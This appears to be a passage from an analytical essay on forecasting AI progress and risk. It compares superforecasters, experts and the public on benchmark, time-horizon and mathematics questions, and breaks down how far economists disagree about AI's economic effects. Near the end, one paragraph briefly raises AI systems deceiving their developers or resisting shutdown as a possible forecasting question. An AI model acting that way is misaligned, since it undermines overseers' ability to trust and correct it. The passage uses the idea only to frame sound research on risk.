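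Experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe this large from any cause by 2100. With rapid progress they put it at 15%, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%.

These figures put a rough limit on how much of the disagreement about risk could come from timelines. Suppose two experts agree that the risk of catastrophe is 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and that these are the only two possibilities. If one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other gives it 60%, their overall risk estimates are 2.8% and 6.8%. Whatever chances they gave to rapid progress by 2030, their estimates could differ by a factor of five at most. The medians in the eight-week debate differed by a factor of more than 150, although for a more extreme kind of catastrophe.

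The limit applies only to people who share the median expert's view of each world. If someone thinks rapid progress would be 100 times as dangerous as slow progress, disagreement about dates could account for much more of their disagreement with others about risk. Progress could also be fast after 2030 in the slow scenario. The Institute's summary gives these conditional risks only for experts. Comparing them with the answers of superforecasters and the public would show whether the groups' estimates converge when they assume the same pace of progress.

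### Splitting disagreement among economists

Researchers have worked out how much of the disagreement about AI's economic effects is about how fast AI will progress and how much is about the consequences of that progress. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and other groups how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030. Participants also forecast US economic growth and other outcomes, both overall and assuming each scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study reports that 69 economists took part.

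Take three imaginary economists, Ruth, Omar and Lena.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth if not | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10% | 6% | 2% | 2.4% |
| Omar | 50% | 6% | 2% | 4.0% |
| Lena | 50% | 2.8% | 2% | 2.4% |

Ruth and Omar disagree only about how fast AI will progress, so their forecasts are identical if both assume rapid progress. Lena and Omar disagree only about what rapid progress would do to the economy, so their forecasts are further apart under that assumption. Someone who saw only the overall forecasts could not tell Ruth's reasons from Lena's.

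Karger and colleagues used a variance decomposition to separate the two. They imagined picking an economist at random, then drawing a scenario and a growth rate from that economist's forecasts, and measured how widely the results would vary. This variance includes both each economist's own uncertainty and the disagreement among economists. For growth in 2030, the variance divides as follows.

| Source of variance | Share |
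|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Of the part that comes from disagreement between economists, about 98% is about the consequences of AI progress and only 2% is about its pace. Economists' growth forecasts within a scenario typically differed from the average by about 0.6 percentage points, while their disagreement about how likely each scenario was shifted expected growth by less than 0.1 points.

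The second number is small partly because the economists did not expect rapid AI progress to change growth much by 2030. Their median growth forecast was 3.3% with rapid progress and 2.0% with slow progress. The middle half of them put the chance of rapid progress between 6.7% and 20%, and moving from one end of that range to the other changes the overall forecast by less than 0.2 percentage points. If they had expected rapid progress to produce 20% growth, the same disagreement about its chances would have changed the overall forecast far more.

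The economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion in 2025, writing, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He may have been thinking of a wider debate that includes people who expect explosive growth. Few of the economists in this survey expected anything close to that, even if AI outperforms humans at most tasks.

The method also tends to give disagreement about consequences more weight. Ruth's and Lena's overall forecasts are equally far from Omar's, but the calculation assigns twice as much variance to Lena's disagreement with him (1.28, against 0.64 for Ruth's). Karger and colleagues also combined slow and moderate progress into one scenario, which hides disagreement about which of the two will happen. The economists gave widely varying probabilities of slow progress, but their growth forecasts for the two scenarios were only about 0.6 points apart,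 so separating them would probably move only about 2% of the variance to disagreement about progress. Both problems are far too small to reverse a ratio of more than 50 to 1.

A more serious problem would arise if economists had imagined different things when they read the description of rapid progress. Someone who doubted that AI could do most human work might have pictured a weaker system and forecast little growth. The decomposition would count this as a disagreement about economics, even though it began as one about AI. Karger and colleagues think participants understood the scenarios in broadly similar ways, because participants' written explanations mostly concerned slow adoption, demographics and past economic trends.

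The result for growth may not hold for catastrophe, because the expert panel's risk estimates were five times as high with rapid progress as with slow. Researchers could run the same calculation on catastrophe forecasts if each panel member estimated the probability of each scenario and the risk of catastrophe in it. They would need to use a logarithmic scale, because otherwise a few very high estimates would account for most of the variance.

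## Whose forecasts of AI progress came true

Some of the AI advances forecast a few years ago have now happened, so researchers can check who predicted them. If the people who know the AI risk arguments best also predicted AI progress best, their forecasts that AGI will come early would deserve more weight. The available scores compare groups, such as experts and superforecasters, that differ only on average in how well they know the arguments.

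### The tournament three years later

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament on existential risk had resolved (172 presumably counts each deadline as a separate question). The resolved questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, bioweapons and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. The median of all participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, so combining many people's forecasts helped far more than picking the best group.

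Both groups underestimated progress in AI, but superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
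| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for gifted secondary-school students. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected AI to reach gold-medal standard in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. AI systems reached it in July 2025.

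Together, the four results favour the experts' view of AI progress by a likelihood ratio of between about 3 and 65, probably nearer to 3. If the results were independent, their ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence. But they all came from the same few years of improvement in language models, and anyone who underestimated that improvement would have missed on all four. If they amount to a single test, the ratio is only about 3.

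The experts' benchmark forecasts may also come from very few people. Only about two dozen experts answered the question on when advanced AI would arrive. If a similar number answered the benchmark questions, three or four unusually optimistic experts could account for much of the difference.

The experts' better forecasts of AI progress could reflect what they had read, since they had spent more time working on existential risk than the superforecasters had. But they also expected faster progress in climate technology, and those forecasts were further off than the superforecasters'. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, while the actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32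 million, while the actual amount was 0.01 million. General optimism about technology would explain the experts' results in both fields, although the experts who answered the climate questions may not have been the ones who answered the AI questions.

Other experts did worse than skilled forecasters. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes Jacob Steinhardt's 2021 contest, in which professional superforecasters predicted scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. They underestimated progress, as did forecasters in a follow-up contest, but experts underestimated it even more. If those experts were mostly ordinary machine learning researchers, working on AI did not improve their forecasts, while the tournament's experts, many of whom worked on existential risk, did comparatively well. That would be weak evidence that familiarity with AI risk arguments improves forecasts, because the comparisons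 involve different people and questions.

### Accuracy and estimates of risk

The Institute also checked whether participants with better scores gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts had given lower estimates of AI risk, but those who were best at predicting events had not.

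Overall accuracy may be a poor measure of how well someone understands AI, though. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and assuming that current trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change would have produced terrible forecasts of AI benchmarks. Because cautious forecasts scored better on most of the 38 questions, a participant could have correctly expected AI to advance quickly and still earned a mediocre score.

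The Institute could repeat the analysis with only the AI questions, but four closely related results are too few to rank individuals reliably. The organisers of LEAP plan a similar analysis with more questions. According to Forecasting Research, they want to identify the panel members who were most accurate on questions such as scores on a hard programming test, and then see what those people believe about other topics.

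### Task length at 80% success

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures this. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, fits a curve that relates task length to an AI system's chance of success, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 80%. The length at 50% success is much greater. For OpenAI's GPT-5, it was 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 25 minutes at 80%, as the LessWrong user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Readers can therefore learn little about one length from a forecast of the other unless someone converts it.

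When the survey opened, the longest task AI could complete with 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. If task length had kept doubling every seven months, as METR originally estimated, it would have reached 3.4 hours by the end of December, almost exactly what the median expert forecast.

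On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which reached 3 hours 6 minutes. Forecasting Research pointed out that this was already close to the experts' and superforecasters' median forecasts, with more than seven months to go. It was above the public's median forecast.

METR's list of measurements still ended with that model in August. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that task length at 50% success was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR has found that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. If the 80% figure also doubled every 3.6 months after May, it would reach about 14 hours by the end of the year. At the old rate of doubling every seven months, it would reach nearly 7 hours. These projections start from a single strong model, so they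 may be too high. But the experts would be right only if the 80% figure rose by just 10% or so after May. All three groups' forecasts were probably too low, and their medians are within half an hour of each other, which is too close to show that any group understood AI better.

The measurements are also rough. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every alternative assumption tested. But a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a forecast that matched METR's published number could still be wrong about what AI can do.

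A second LEAP question may separate the groups better. Superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks at 80% success by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2037. Extrapolating from May's measurement at the two growth rates puts that milestone between October 2026 and February 2027. If it arrives that early, superforecasters will have been the closest, although their AI forecasts were further off than the experts' in the 2022 tournament. They may have learned from underestimating AI before, and doing so would not require knowledge of alignment or instrumental convergence.

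### The Riemann hypothesis

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, which is about how prime numbers are distributed. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of code long, and that two organisations behind the proof-checking program Lean endorsed the proof the next day.

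| Chance that AI helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem | By 2027 | By 2030 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most doubtful quarter of experts | – | 10% or less | 30% or less |
| Median expert | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Most confident quarter of experts | – | 50% or more | 81% or more |

The proof came before the first of these dates. This result favours the experts who thought it more likely, since one who gave 50% by 2030 assigned five times as much probability to the outcome as one who gave 10%. It does not favour experts, superforecasters or the public as a group, because LEAP found that their forecasts were largely similar. A single 10% event also does not show that the median expert was badly calibrated.

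The forecasters' written explanations show that people can be right partly for the wrong reasons. Many confident forecasters cited a statement by Google DeepMind's head. It turned out to be about Navier–Stokes, a problem concerning the flow of fluids, and a different company's model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. An expert who gave a 50% chance because of that statement was right about the outcome but wrong about how it would happen.

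Other confident forecasters had argued that mathematics suits AI because a computer can verify the answer. This reason has held up much better, because Lean made it possible to check millions of lines of code in a day. The doubters thought current language models could not produce the deep new ideas these problems require, and some thought AI would need an entirely new architecture. The proof is evidence against these views, though perhaps less than it first seems. Alpöge describes guiding the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The question required only substantial help from AI, so the proof could satisfy it even if much of the insight was Alpöge's, as a doubter could argue.

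Some forecasts were low because of the prize rules, not because of doubts about AI's abilities. The rules require at least two years between publication of a solution and an award, so many doubters said 2027 and 2030 were almost impossible. They had apparently taken the question to be about winning the prize. On that reading, someone who expected AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 could still have given a very low chance for 2027.

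None of the reasons LEAP lists for high or low forecasts mentions the AI risk arguments. Accuracy seems to have depended on knowing how AI was doing in mathematics and judging correctly whether its progress would continue.

### Forecasts from people who know the arguments well

Several people who have studied AI risk for years have published forecasts that others can now check, and they have erred in both directions. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, included a curve that had AI completing four-hour tasks with an 80% success rate by the end of that year. In August 2025, a commenter replying to tdo pointed out that GPT-5's result of 25 minutes was strong evidence against the curve. The figure was only 1.5 hours in April 2026, so progress on this measure was much slower than the scenario had assumed.

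By another measure, progress has been faster than the scenario predicted. In November 2026, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts this several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. The scenario therefore predicted one kind of progress too early and another too late, and its overall accuracy depends on which measure one chooses.

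In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought there were reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025. Such progress might have let AI complete eight-hour tasks with 50% success by August, but the task length GPT-5 reached at that success rate was less than a third of that. He concluded that progress had been only somewhat faster than the historical rate.

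Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thought she had made the opposite mistake. In January 2026 she forecast that AI would be able to complete 24-hour tasks at 50% success by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that the task length would be between 15 and 40 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called this forecast much too conservative. By then METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about 12 hours, and she expected more than 100 hours by December. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours at 50% success. METR had introduced harder tasks between the two measurements, so the comparison is inexact, but her original forecast currently looks more accurate than her revised one.

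Cotra's correction shows that a single noisy result can easily mislead an expert. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Cotra knew this and said she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, but still more than quadrupled her forecast.

These forecasters knew the risk arguments extremely well, and their errors were at least as large as those of someone who simply extended the trend. However, a few prominent people are not a fair sample, and they chose what to forecast and when. The arguments about alignment and instrumental convergence also do not imply any particular task length for next December, so there is no obvious reason knowing them should have helped.

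### How far accuracy carries over to timelines and risk

Being right about the next few years of AI progress is some evidence about AGI timelines. Suppose a forecaster gives the fast model of AI progress a weight of 0.2, and so puts AGI by 2040 at 20%. If the tournament's AI results were three times as likely under the fast model as under the alternative, she should raise its weight to 0.43 and her forecast to 31%. Later results that also favour the fast model, such as the Riemann proof, would be reason to raise her forecast further, but only to the extent that they add evidence beyond the earlier results.

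These results may exaggerate how fast AI is progressing in general. Forecasting organisations prefer questions they can resolve clearly, so they often ask about tasks with checkable answers, which are also the tasks on which developers can most easily train AI systems by trial and error. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI did much worse when METR tested its judgement by asking models to design new tests of AI. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. A skeptic who expects AGI to take decades because AI will be slow to acquire good judgement could still be right, even though they would have lost points on nearly every question discussed here.

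Accuracy on AI progress has much less bearing on disagreements about danger. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% if AGI arrives by 2070. Even if they became certain that AGI would arrive by then, their risk estimate would rise only to that 1%, still below the AI experts' 1.2%. They might also raise the 1%, because earlier AGI would leave more time for disaster before 2100, but their estimate was only 3% even with an extra century.

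None of the tournament's four AI results concerned whether AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. To test the arguments about danger, researchers would need questions that people who accept those arguments would answer differently from skeptics, such as how often AI systems deceive their developers or resist being switched off in ordinary use. Even then, a skeptic could accept that such behaviour is common but still expect people to correct it before it does serious harm.

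Researchers could also study why accurate forecasters were accurate. They could sort the written explanations from the tournament and LEAP by the reasons people gave, then compare the scores of those who cited computing trends, the risk arguments, or neither. If people who cited computing trends did better even among superforecasters, their advantage would be harder to attribute to general optimism about technology or to the people they associate with.

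The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he has, that would favour the experts' view of timing by a factor of nine, but if he hasn't, it would favour the superforecasters' view by a factor of only about 1.1, because both groups thought he probably wouldn't.
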